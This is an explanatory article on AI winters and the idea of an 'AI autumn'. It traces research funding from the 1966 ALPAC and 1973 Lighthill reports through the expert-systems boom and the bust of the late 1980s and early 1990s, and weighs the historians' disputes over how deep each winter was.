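# AI winter or AI autumn: whether research funding will collapse or shift to narrow applications

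## What an AI winter and an AI autumn are, and who pays for AI research

Since the field began in the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) has gone through several cycles of high hopes and generous funding followed by disappointment and cuts. Researchers call the lean periods AI winters, meaning deep falls in total funding for AI research that last years. Since about 2020, some observers have forecast a milder outcome, an AI autumn, in which total funding stays roughly the same but moves from general-purpose AI to narrow applications.

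General-purpose AI is designed for a wide range of tasks. It includes large language models (LLMs), the programs behind today's chatbots, and would include artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that could do nearly everything as well as a person. A narrow application is a system built or adapted for one task or field, such as reading medical scans or designing drugs. Research funding pays for finding new methods or results, not for buildings, chips or sales.

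Some definitions of an AI winter include more than reduced funding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, also includes disappointment and loss of confidence. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds further signs: researchers avoid the term AI in their proposals, companies shut down pilot projects, and writers explain why the technology failed. Confidence and funding tend to fall together, but either can fall without the other. A laboratory needs steady funding to survive, but it can last for years with bad press.

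### The warning of 1984

The usual source for the phrase "AI winter" is a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. The panel met in Austin, Texas, in the middle of a boom in expert systems, which are programs of hand-written rules that imitate a specialist's decisions. The transcript appeared the next year as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened the discussion with a worst case set five years ahead:

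1. The Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its self-driving vehicles don't work. (This was a program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.)
2. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build a new kind of computer, leads nowhere, and the Japanese government leaves computing.
3. Every startup company fails.
4. Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and the other large companies lose interest.
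5. A backlash follows, and "you can't get money for anything connected with AI".
6. Researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

McDermott said that "some" already called this condition the AI Winter. He thought neither the full scenario nor a milder version was very likely, and he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public to keep it that way. In the last step of his scenario, researchers rename their projects. This would make a winter harder to measure, because a renamed project drops out of a count of "AI" funding even if its money continues. Mitchell, who finished a doctorate in 1990, recalls being advised to keep "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

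Later accounts disagree about who gave the warning. An archived 2014 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* credits Roger Schank, who was on the panel, and Marvin Minsky, who was not. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), citing a 1993 history, says the same two men spoke of a winter in the 1970s. The transcript mentions Minsky as a guest, along with one of the panelists, at a seminar Isaac Asimov had organized earlier that week. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, credits Drew McDermott and quotes nearly all of his scenario. Mitchell also credits McDermott, but replaces his mention of the Strategic Computing Initiative with "[funding]". This obscures how the winter comes about in McDermott's version, where particular projects fail first and the general loss of money comes near the end.

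Schank, also at Yale, described how the failure of some projects could cost other researchers their grants. Large companies were setting up AI groups with staff who, in many cases, had read one book on the subject. He expected these groups to produce less than their employers hoped, and the company presidents to then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the officials who ran AI programs. On this account, complaints from disappointed companies threaten government funding, and the press hardly matters.

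John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not to be confused with Drew McDermott) doubted the whole premise. He went through the false hopes a customer might have: that AI could already do almost anything, that a day's training was enough to build a system, that every project would succeed, and that a finished system would never make mistakes. In each case, he argued, the disappointed customer would become better informed and stay, as long as a fair share of the projects proved useful. He had no figures to support this, and neither did an audience member who objected that companies with barely trained staff did have high expectations and were getting much of the big money.

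Schank's second fear was closer to what people now call an AI autumn than to a winter. He reported a conversation with a DARPA representative who had more money for scientific research than there were scientists to take it. Applied work paid better, so people left science to build products. The "dark ages" that Schank warned of could therefore arrive while funding was still plentiful. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University was more optimistic about a similar prospect. He expected an "AI dusk" in which the bubble would shrink and grow less fragile. Useful techniques would spin off into ordinary software, and AI researchers could go back to research. His dusk is mild, like an autumn, but its researchers move from applications to basic questions.

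### What people have meant by an AI autumn

The word "autumn" has had several meanings in this debate, and most of them have little to do with funding. Jeff Bigham of Carnegie Mellon used it to mean a harvest in The Next Web's *Autumn is coming* (April 2019), where he forecast that the hype would pass and useful AI would follow.

The better-known use came nine months later in *Researchers*, a BBC article by the journalist Sam Shead published on 12 January 2020. Shead asked AI researchers whether a winter was near, and several described a slowdown. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University spoke of a "general feeling of plateau", and Gary Marcus of New York University said there was a growing realization that existing techniques would only go so far. Shead added that talk of AGI had lost credibility over the 2010s and that the best systems still excelled only at a narrow range of tasks. Some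 researchers thought "winter" was the wrong word, because billions were still going into AI and more breakthroughs seemed likely. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield University, said he liked the term "AI autumn", and several others agreed.

Nobody in the BBC article said that funders would move money from one kind of AI to another. Koray Kavukcuoglu, then vice president of research at the AI company DeepMind, predicted something close to the opposite, a decade of renewed efforts to make AI more general. A later "AI autumn" essay in the online magazine Big Think did not explicitly describe a shift in funding either. The idea that an AI autumn involves such a shift is a reasonable inference from two of Shead's observations, that money was still available and that the successes were narrow, but it should not be attributed to Sharkey.

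Two more recent sources use the term differently. In *The end of the winters* (2025), the blogger Carlos Fenollosa proposed "AI autumn" as a new term. Fenollosa thinks AI shares are overpriced but that the models and hardware would keep their value after a crash, much as railroads outlived the companies that built them. If capital dried up, Fenollosa expects researchers would turn to smaller and more efficient models. This view is optimistic about technical progress, but such a loss of research funding would still be a winter by the definition above if it lasted for years. Gartner's *The AI Seasons Are Changing. Is Your Strategy?* (2026), a market-research firm's guide for executives, uses "AI fall" for a period in which innovation continues, a few large providers take most of the gains and public mistrust grows. Gartner rates this the most probable next phase, and it could happen while research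 budgets rise.

Senator comes closer to the financial sense by listing three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", the technology fails to meet expectations and a winter follows. In "realism", the bubble deflates slowly until people understand what the technology can do, and the technology becomes a component of larger systems. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. An autumn would be a kind of realism in which research money also ends up in specific uses.

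### Who pays, and how fast they can leave

Governments, companies, investors and philanthropists fund AI research. They want different things from it, and some can withdraw their funding faster than others.

Governments pay for AI research through grants, contracts and their own laboratories. They want military strength, a competitive economy, or knowledge that no company would pay for. Their funding changes slowly, because legislatures vote budgets in advance and awards often run for several years. Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA on the 1984 panel, said that government funding is hard to start but then tends to continue for some time, and he pointed to new AI efforts in the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. A questioner reminded him of DARPA's speech understanding program, which ran from 1970 to 1975, looked like a failure to its sponsors and ended in severe cuts. Ohlander, who was not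 there at the time, said the cuts were political, because officials wanted to pay for newer things, and that most of the AI program survived. He called the chance of a repetition "nil", but the bust of the late 1980s soon proved him wrong. His explanation is still useful, because a government may drop a line of research when something else catches its attention, without having judged the research itself.

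Companies pay for research from their budgets and expect products, lower costs or protection against a rival in return. Managers can change these budgets at the yearly review, or within weeks if they are willing to lay people off. In 1984 Schank listed Xerox, Hewlett-Packard, Exxon and several others as companies with new AI groups. Today the most prominent company research happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Companies also fund university research, so some academic posts depend partly on a company's willingness to pay. Shead's article mentions one example, Neil Lawrence, Cambridge's first DeepMind-funded professor of machine learning.

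Investors buy a share of a company and hope to sell it for more. *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, imagines a winter in which investors leave for "greener pastures". It reports that venture funds, which buy stakes in young companies, put $9.3 billion into AI startups in 2018. Someone who owns shares in a listed company can sell them in seconds, and the company loses no cash because the buyer pays the seller. A venture fund, by contrast, usually can't take back money it has already invested, but it can refuse to join the next round of funding. A startup that spends more than it earns then lasts until its cash runs out.

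Philanthropists, who don't appear in Drew McDermott's worst case, expect no profit. They pay for answers to a question they care about, or for a public benefit, as in "AI for social good", the usual name for projects that apply AI to problems such as health, education or climate. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, for example, runs a multiyear program on animal, human and machine intelligence, and one of its grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, supports a summer institute. A foundation that withdraws from a field will normally pay out the grants it has promised and then decline to renew them. How long it keeps funding AI depends much more on its endowment and its trustees' interests than on whether AI makes money.

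The four sources also overlap. Haigh reports that Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge for computers, received more than $500 million from a US government-sponsored consortium of companies. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around £400 million and then funded research that investors had previously backed. So when one funder leaves, another can become less committed, as Schank feared, or can step in.

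### A fall in shares, a cut in building, a cut in research

A fall in share prices, a cut in capital spending, and a cut in research funding are separate events, but news reports often treat them as one. Capital spending is what companies pay for long-lived assets, which in AI are mainly data centers and chips.

A hypothetical company has $60 billion a year to spend from its older business. It puts $40 billion into data centers and chips and $10 billion into AI research. In March its share price falls by 30 percent, but its income stays the same and it keeps paying all its researchers. In September the managers postpone half of the planned building, reducing capital spending to $20 billion. Builders and chipmakers lose orders, but the research budget stays at $10 billion. The following January the managers close two laboratories and reduce research spending to $6 billion. Only the January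 decision is a cut in research funding. If many funders made similar cuts and kept them in place for years, the result would be an AI winter.

These events can happen in a different order, and some may not happen at all. Managers might cut research to keep building while the share price rises. A fall in the share price most directly harms a company that has to sell new shares to pay its staff. Research and capital spending overlap a little, because researchers need chips for their experiments and accountants generally record chips as capital spending. In the example, researchers would have less computing power after September than they had planned for, even though their budget had not changed.

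### How much money, and for what

The amount of money for AI research and the kind of AI its funders want are separate questions, so a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other.

| | Funders stay with general-purpose AI | Funders turn to narrow applications |
|---|---|---|
| **Total roughly holds** | The boom levels off | AI autumn |
| **Total falls deeply for years** | AI winter, same aims | AI winter, narrower aims |

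The bottom right corner, where funding both shrinks and narrows, is easy to overlook because people tend to present winter and autumn as alternatives. Senator writes that in the winter that began in the late 1980s, research funding shrank and what remained tended to favor specific applications, such as image understanding and planning, over more general approaches. A shift to narrow work is therefore an autumn only if total funding also holds up.

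Spending on narrow applications has become harder to separate from spending on general-purpose AI, because many narrow applications now run on general-purpose models. Senator found that four of the nine papers on deployed applications at a 2025 conference on innovative uses of AI had LLMs in their titles. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant for reading scans, and the assistant's maker pays a frontier lab to use its model. Part of the hospital's payment may help train the next general-purpose system, even though the hospital only wanted a narrow tool.

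Research money can still be roughly sorted by what the researchers are trying to find out. A team trying to improve a model's reasoning across all subjects is doing general-purpose work, while a team testing whether the same model can read chest X-rays safely is doing narrow work. A hospital's payment for the model is revenue, and it becomes research funding only if the company that receives it spends it on research.

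## The cuts of 1966 to 1974 and the dispute over a first winter

Popular histories often describe a first AI winter from about 1974 to 1980 and trace it to three decisions about public money. An American committee condemned machine translation in 1966, a British mathematician attacked much of AI research in a report published in 1973, and the US Congress tied military research money to military needs. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh argues that this winter never happened. The three decisions had different targets, and only the British one judged general-purpose AI.

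### Machine translation in the United States, 1966

For about a decade the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency had paid for research on machine translation. In October 1963 the NSF's director, acting for all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), had become disillusioned with it.

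ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) accepted two reasons for funding machine translation research: the science was challenging and relevant to the funding agency, or the work clearly promised cheaper or better translation soon. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly funded the research for the second reason, so it compared machines with human translators.

The committee found no shortage of translators. One government office, the Joint Publications Research Service, had 4,000 of them under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee also cited a study in which people read the same Russian documents in human and machine translation. In physics, readers of raw machine output scored 29 percent lower on comprehension and read 21 percent more slowly than readers of human translations. After a human editor corrected the output, the gaps were 13 and 11 percent.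 But editing was expensive. An Air Force facility in Ohio spent $36 per thousand Russian words on edited machine translation, $40 on its own human translators and $33 on outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per thousand English words.

Some of the committee's other evidence was weaker. It printed samples from four recent systems and remarked that sentences from a 1954 demonstration read better. Hutchins objects that the 1954 program could handle only a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems translated text that nobody had prepared for them. Some users were also happier than the committee's findings suggest. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found that 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory regularly used unedited machine translations because they got them much sooner than human ones.

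The committee put government spending at about $20 million over ten years. The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to the report, attributes $11.9 million to the Defense Department, $6.6 million to the NSF and $1.3 million to the CIA. Hutchins thinks that American research on machine translation received $12 million to $13 million, because the $20 million also covered computer equipment and work on other subjects.

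According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years. A few projects survived for a while, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Others had closed before the committee reported, and Georgetown University's project, which the committee singled out for criticism, had received nothing since 1963. Nelson wrote that the sponsors had been losing hope and cutting funds for four or five years. But the appendix shows that funding did not fall steadily. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in fiscal year 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964 and fell to $680,000 in 1965. The NSF gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) larger grants in 1962 and 1964 than in any earlier year. So the report probably hastened a withdrawal that some sponsors had already begun.

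Machine translation was a narrow application, and the committee wanted part of its funding to go to basic science instead. That would have been the reverse of an AI autumn, in which funding shifts to narrow applications. Pierce proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The agencies had spent an average of about $2 million a year on machine translation. He made the proposal because colleagues feared that the report, read alone, would end support for linguistics too. It was only a suggestion, since the academy committee that forwarded it had not weighed it against the NSF's other programs.

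### Britain and general machine intelligence, 1973

The Science Research Council (SRC), Britain's main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, according to Lighthill (1972) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Its head, Brian Flowers, therefore asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, to survey the field. McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, notes that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with it. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, cites an expenses estimate for 39 days' work. The SRC published the report in 1973 with comments from four other scientists.

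Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- Category A was advanced automation, such as programs to read printed characters, design machine parts or guide missiles.
- Category B was building robots, and it also served as a "bridge" between the other two. It included most work toward a general machine intelligence.
- Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and behavior.

Lighthill saw real achievements in A and C, but thought B had mostly failed. His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to check. If a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, there are 100 possible two-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. A general method that solves a toy problem can therefore be useless on a real one unless programmers add detailed knowledge of the task. Lighthill expected that within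 25 years A and C would merge into neighboring fields and researchers would give up on B.

The categories were open to dispute. Lighthill admitted that the combinatorial explosion had also defeated hopes in category A, for programs that prove mathematical theorems. He highly praised one program in category B, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which discussed a small world of toy blocks in English, but added that "one swallow does not make a summer". McCarthy replied that if one took the categories seriously, most AI researchers would lose intellectual contact with Lighthill at once. Agar finds it ironic that Donald Michie, whose AI laboratory at Edinburgh had the most to lose, had drawn a very similar map of the field for the SRC in the 1960s, with machine intelligence near the bridge.

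Historians differ on how much the SRC wanted this verdict. Agar shows that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, calls the steer "quite strong" and links it to cost, since Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centers, both wanted expensive American computers. Haigh writes that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, but *Lighthill 17 years on end of a shotgun divorce* denies that the SRC's governing council commissioned it. Edinburgh's researchers were by then also quarreling over administrative work and access to computers.

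Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly" after the report, but gives no figures. Some of the people and ideas continued with other support. Richard Gregory, a founder of the Edinburgh group, had already left in 1970 with money from the Medical Research Council. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who sided with Lighthill, held a Royal Society professorship from 1968 to 1988 and moved his work to Sussex in 1974. In his comment on the report, he coined the term "cognitive science" for the use of computers to understand the mind. Work under that name is hard to count, as are the renamed projects in Drew McDermott's scenario.

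AI research also continued at Edinburgh. Defending his own record in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill maintained that his report had helped this research to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". That year, two other scientists reviewing British AI research called for a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

Agar attributes the report to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. According to an obituary Agar cites, Lighthill held back a pioneering paper on the noise of moving air for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. In the 1982 letter, Lighthill complained of people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry. On this reading, he was happy for engineers to automate factories and for scientists to model the brain, but he objected to funding a separate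 science of general intelligence that would join the two.

This makes the report an early precedent for an AI autumn. A funder can reject general machine intelligence and still back applied work, because of its beliefs about what research is for as well as disappointment with results. But the report is a precedent for the funder's preference more than for the spending. In a true autumn, the SRC would have spent roughly as much on applied AI as it saved on general AI, and Bushell's account suggests a smaller total with narrower aims. The division between general and applied work was also rough. James Fleck, whose 1982 study Agar cites, observed that Michie favored large projects with possible industrial uses and had helped launch a company to sell his department's software. Agar asks whether Lighthill knew this or set it aside.

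### Congress and military research, 1969

The US Congress acted for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the military had too much power over university research. The resulting law, the Mansfield Amendment, restricted the Defense Department to basic research with "direct and apparent" usefulness for specific military functions. Haigh places the amendment in 1973, but the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates it to November 1969 and identifies the act that contained it, Public Law 91-121.

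This mattered to AI because ARPA, later renamed DARPA, was by far the field's largest American sponsor and had supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review or a list of promised results. At MIT, Project MAC spent nearly $800,000 of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. After 1969, ARPA's managers had to justify such work by its immediate military use.

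The elite laboratories seem to have lost more freedom than money. The National Research Council found that ARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much", although officials demanded more interim reports and tangible results. In 1971, two years after the amendment, ARPA started the speech understanding program that the 1984 panel later argued about, and committed $3 million a year to it for five years. This record is hard to reconcile with the usual story, as told in Technology's Stories, that ARPA "sobered up" at the start of the 1970s and began to cut AI funding because the field's pioneers had not kept their promises.

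Cuts came later in particular areas. ARPA had intended to follow the speech program with another five years of work, but ended the program instead. HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon system, came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems, so people disagreed about whether the program had failed. IBM and other companies kept working on speech recognition, and the leading commercial product of the late 1990s descended from another Carnegie Mellon system in the program.

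After a Defense Department panel that included leading AI researchers raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, ARPA also moved money from robotics to research with a defined military mission. The loss of robotics funding hurt the Stanford Research Institute. Fleck credited Lighthill's report with sharpening the focus of AI research, but the computer scientist Saul Amarel said "it didn't affect this country". The National Research Council cites both views without choosing between them.

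### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh argues that most histories of the period follow a handful of famous laboratories, so he looked elsewhere for signs of the field's size. He first examined membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

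His second source was Google's Ngram viewer, which counts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then grew steadily through 1980. A collapse of the field in the 1970s also seems unlikely because the 1977 international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants and American researchers founded a national association for AI in 1979.

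None of these figures measures funding, however. Someone could join SIGART out of curiosity, or while working in another branch of computing, without ever receiving an AI grant. Several books attacked AI, and these also raised the count of the phrase. Use of the phrase stalled in the 1960s even though ARPA was funding AI generously. Haigh's column gives no membership count for the late 1980s, when he agrees that a winter began, so it is unclear whether membership fell even then.

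Haigh concedes that the elite laboratories would have felt any ARPA slowdown most. Their researchers and graduates were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, which could explain why AI researchers remember a winter that doesn't appear in the field's membership figures. A professor who had once won a large contract on a handshake and now had to write reports for it had reason to remember the 1970s as a bad decade, even if the contract was nearly as large as before.

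The evidence on total research funding in the United States supports Haigh's view. Machine translation had its own winter and robotics lost funding, but the National Research Council's account doesn't support a general collapse. That account draws mostly on published histories and interviews with the heads of AI centers, and little on the funding agencies' records, so its statement about the three universities rests on informed judgment rather than a series of budgets. The case for a British winter is stronger, but without funding figures nobody can say how deep it was.

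### What the archives can show about causes

Letters and grant records are most useful for establishing the order of events. The ALPAC report can't have ended Georgetown's funding, which had stopped three years earlier, and Lighthill can't have inspired a law that Congress passed in 1969. Agar's research in Lighthill's papers shows that the SRC was guiding the review before it had a result. This evidence weakens the story that a neutral expert reported failure and funding then disappeared.

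Such records can't show what a funder would have done without a critical report. If Lighthill had praised Edinburgh, the SRC might still have refused to buy American computers, or quarrels might still have broken up the laboratory. Officials also choose which reasons to write down, and they can cite a critical report as a respectable reason for a cut they already want to make. A better test would compare British AI with other fields that asked the SRC for costly equipment in the same years but faced no hostile review. If grants to those fields fell about as far, the report mattered less than its reputation suggests.

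## The expert-systems boom and the winter that followed

Drew McDermott warned of an AI bust in 1984, and it began about three years later. It followed a boom in expert systems, which were narrow applications almost by definition. This is some evidence against the view that narrow, useful AI will keep its funding when larger hopes fade.

### How an expert system worked

An expert system combined a set of rules with an inference engine, a general program that chose which rules to apply. The rules recorded what a specialist knew, usually in the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion". Some engines worked forward from known facts to conclusions, and others worked backward from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. Because the rules were separate from the engine, Stanford researchers could remove the medical rules from Mycin, their program for diagnosing blood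 infections, and reuse its engine for other subjects. Companies later sold empty engines as "shells".

Knowledge engineers interviewed a specialist, drafted rules and ran the system on test cases. When it made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led much of this work, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional.

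The most famous example was XCON, also called R1, at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC made VAX computers, and its staff had to turn each customer's requirements into an exact configuration for the factory. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who argued on the 1984 panel that disappointed customers would stay, designed XCON to automate this. A simplified rule might read: if the order includes a disk drive and no cabinet has room for it, add a cabinet. The engine would apply that rule, update the order and look for the next rule that matched.

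The first version of XCON had 480 rules. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that almost every textbook or magazine article on expert systems explained that XCON had removed a lengthy review and shortened delivery times by months. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even at $200,000 a year each, they would have cost about $12 million a year, so by DEC's own figures the systems still paid for themselves. Few other companies could afford such a team, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Managers who bought expert systems to replace scarce experts found that they had to hire these specialists to maintain them.

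According to Senator, expert systems also gave unreliable answers at the edge of their subject, lacked common sense, handled uncertain information badly and could not learn. Many automated only a small part of someone's job. Doctors, for example, spend little of their time on diagnosis, so even a good diagnostic program saved them little work.

### How the money came and went

Governments provided much of their funding out of fear of Japan, whose Fifth Generation project aimed in part to let people use computers in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to present the project as a major economic threat to the United States and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain started the Alvey program, which committed about £350 million to AI and other computing research, and European governments set up a joint program, ESPRIT.

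DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress direct military uses. Its managers assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers became faster. Speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed, and DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the cancellation of the initiative's new AI spending to 1988. According to a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman that Haigh quotes, DARPA's leaders then redirected computer research money from AI to high-performance numerical computing. Federal budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed to the decision.

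The other government programs faded more slowly. The British government did not renew Alvey when it ended in 1990. Japan's project moved away from its original goals during the 1990s. Cyc, the attempt to write down everyday knowledge, moved to a private company in 1994 as the consortium that had funded it began to break up.

Companies were spending heavily too. Senator cites the usual estimate of about $1 billion invested in expert systems in 1985. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use, and startups sold tools and advice. Peter Hart, who left an industrial AI laboratory to found one of these startups in 1983, recalled that new ones seemed to appear every week.

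Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated were among the best-known startups selling Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold their own versions. The main customers were research laboratories, which bought few machines. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market and could improve them faster and charge less. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, but this did not by itself make AI research harder, because AI programs could run on the cheaper workstations.

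The companies that sold shells had a different problem. Customers wanted finished systems for their own line of business, but a shell came empty. The buyer still had to collect a specialist's knowledge, which was most of the cost of an expert system. Haigh contrasts this market with the one for relational databases, which also began with disputed ideas, university prototypes and startups. Database companies such as Oracle thrived because their products became standard for storing corporate data. Oracle later added rule-based processing to its software, so some expert-system technology survived in the more successful product.

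Even so, not all the startups failed as quickly as in Drew McDermott's worst case. Senator follows four of the best-known tool companies. Carnegie Group was acquired in 1998 and Inference Corporation in 1999, Teknowledge stopped operating between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. A company could shrink and survive for many years after investors lost interest in the field.

### How deep the fall was

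One common measure is attendance at AAAI's annual conference, which by one count fell 74 percent, from 5,334 people in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. Sources from the boom years broadly support the starting figure. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* gives "some 5100" for 1986, and Clancey and Mazzetti, in *AAAI News*, report a paid attendance of 5,588 in 1988. So 1986 was probably not the peak, and the fall from 1988 would be 75 percent. The 1988 total excludes about 1,700 exhibitor staff, and including them would make the fall steeper. AI Index (2018), a Stanford report on trends in AI, charts attendance since 1984 using the organizers' numbers, some of which are estimates.

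The evidence for the low figure in 1993 is indirect but consistent with a sharp decline. According to the minutes in AAAI (1993), the society's council heard that March that income from exhibits had "plummeted" because industry had turned to other things. Membership had fallen for two years, and magazine advertising was down. Exhibitors may have started to leave by 1988, when the conference had 96 of them, down from 110 in 1986, even though attendance had risen.

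Attendance is a poor measure of research, however. Only 43 percent of those at the 1988 conference, about 2,400 people, came from research, education or consulting. The other 57 percent could have stopped coming without any loss to research. Since attendance fell to 1,379, that group must have shrunk by at least 1,000 as well, but those who left may have been consultants, or researchers who now preferred a specialized conference. Haigh notes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that two general conferences dominated AI in the 1980s, while by the early 2010s researchers had spread across about a dozen.

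AAAI survived the bust on its savings. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls that the boom brought the society substantial income, which he and the finance committee had professional managers invest. In 1992 AAAI had a surplus of about $175,000, but it would have lost more than $200,000 without the roughly $465,000 it earned from interest, dividends and sales of securities. It still had almost $7 million, a reserve few university laboratories could match, and was giving out scholarships and workshop grants.

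The other measures reach their lowest points in different years:

- **News coverage.** *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a study of 30 years of news articles, finds a fall from about 1987 to a low in 1995.
- **Conferences.** Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its low around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to Haigh.
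- **Books.** By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still falling.

This helps explain why accounts disagree about how long the winter lasted. Senator dates its end to the mid-1990s, while Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. Haigh measures AI's popularity as a brand, which recovered long after many AI researchers had found useful work.

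None of these figures measures research budgets. Haigh writes that grants became harder to get, which reduced openings for graduate students and junior researchers, but neither he nor Senator gives yearly totals. Haigh has found no evidence that AI courses vanished or that established professors left the field in large numbers. In 1991, well into the bust, the two main American computing societies published a model curriculum that made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every computer science student. The best-supported conclusion is that commercial interest collapsed and research grants shrank by an unknown amount, while university teaching held up.

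### Hendler's three conditions

James Hendler, who chaired AAAI's symposium committee during the winter, later offered an explanation that doesn't depend mainly on broken promises. *NLP Meets the World* summarizes his 2008 account, in which three conditions came together:

1. The US government had cut AI funding in the 1970s. The effects took five to ten years to appear because approved projects ran their course.
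2. AI lost credit for its successes. Expert systems worked in industry, but AI researchers "disowned" them in favor of topics where they had made less progress.
3. Computers powerful enough for AI became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the established order among research groups.

The funding delay is the hardest explanation to accept. A cut in 1974 would have taken effect between 1979 and 1984, when governments and companies were investing heavily in AI. The National Research Council also found that AI funding at the leading American universities barely fell in the early 1970s. A delay may still explain why some laboratories were weak when the later cuts came, because the end of a grant in 1974 could leave a department without a generation of doctoral students. But the new programs of 1983 would have hidden much of that damage.

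The loss of credit has better support. Senator counted words in the titles of papers at AAAI's conference on deployed applications, which began in 1989. The word "expert" appeared in 6 of 30 titles that year and in 5 of 16 in both 1993 and 1994. Over the same period, expert systems disappeared from the titles at AAAI's main research conference. People running the systems kept the name after researchers had dropped it. The shrinking number of application papers could also suggest that AI was being used less, but the conference's chair blamed a 1993 drop in submissions on academic requirements that did not suit authors from industry.

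Cheap hardware explains the timing of the Lisp machine collapse well. It is less convincing as a cause of lower research funding, since a laboratory that pays less for its computers can do more with the same grant. Cheap hardware could have hurt the most prestigious laboratories, whose expensive equipment had given them an advantage, while helping everyone else.

### Work under other names

In the early 1990s, "AI" became a bad label for a product or a proposal. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's (1994) reported that companies found it wise to hide their use of AI. Researchers chose titles such as "informatics" or "analytics" instead, according to *A brief history of AI* (2021). *Whither AI*, a recollection of 1993 to 1995, describes how AAAI's leaders struggled to define the field and to explain what fundamental questions AI could answer and what it could contribute to technology in the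 following decade.

Some of this was renaming. Programs that automated office procedures with hand-written rules were called expert systems in the 1980s. In the 1990s companies sold the same basic idea as "business logic", and rules became central to network security. Some groups that had built expert systems inside large companies continued under new titles.

Other work that people now count as AI had never been called that. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group built speech recognizers that learned from large amounts of text how likely one word was to follow another. By 1984 their system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed a night to process each sentence. IBM didn't regard this as AI, even though DARPA had classed its own 1970s speech program as AI. In the late 1980s IBM applied similar statistics to machine translation, the field that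 ALPAC had helped to shut down, and by about 1992 such methods had become standard in language research. By the end of the 1990s consumers could buy dictation software for home computers.

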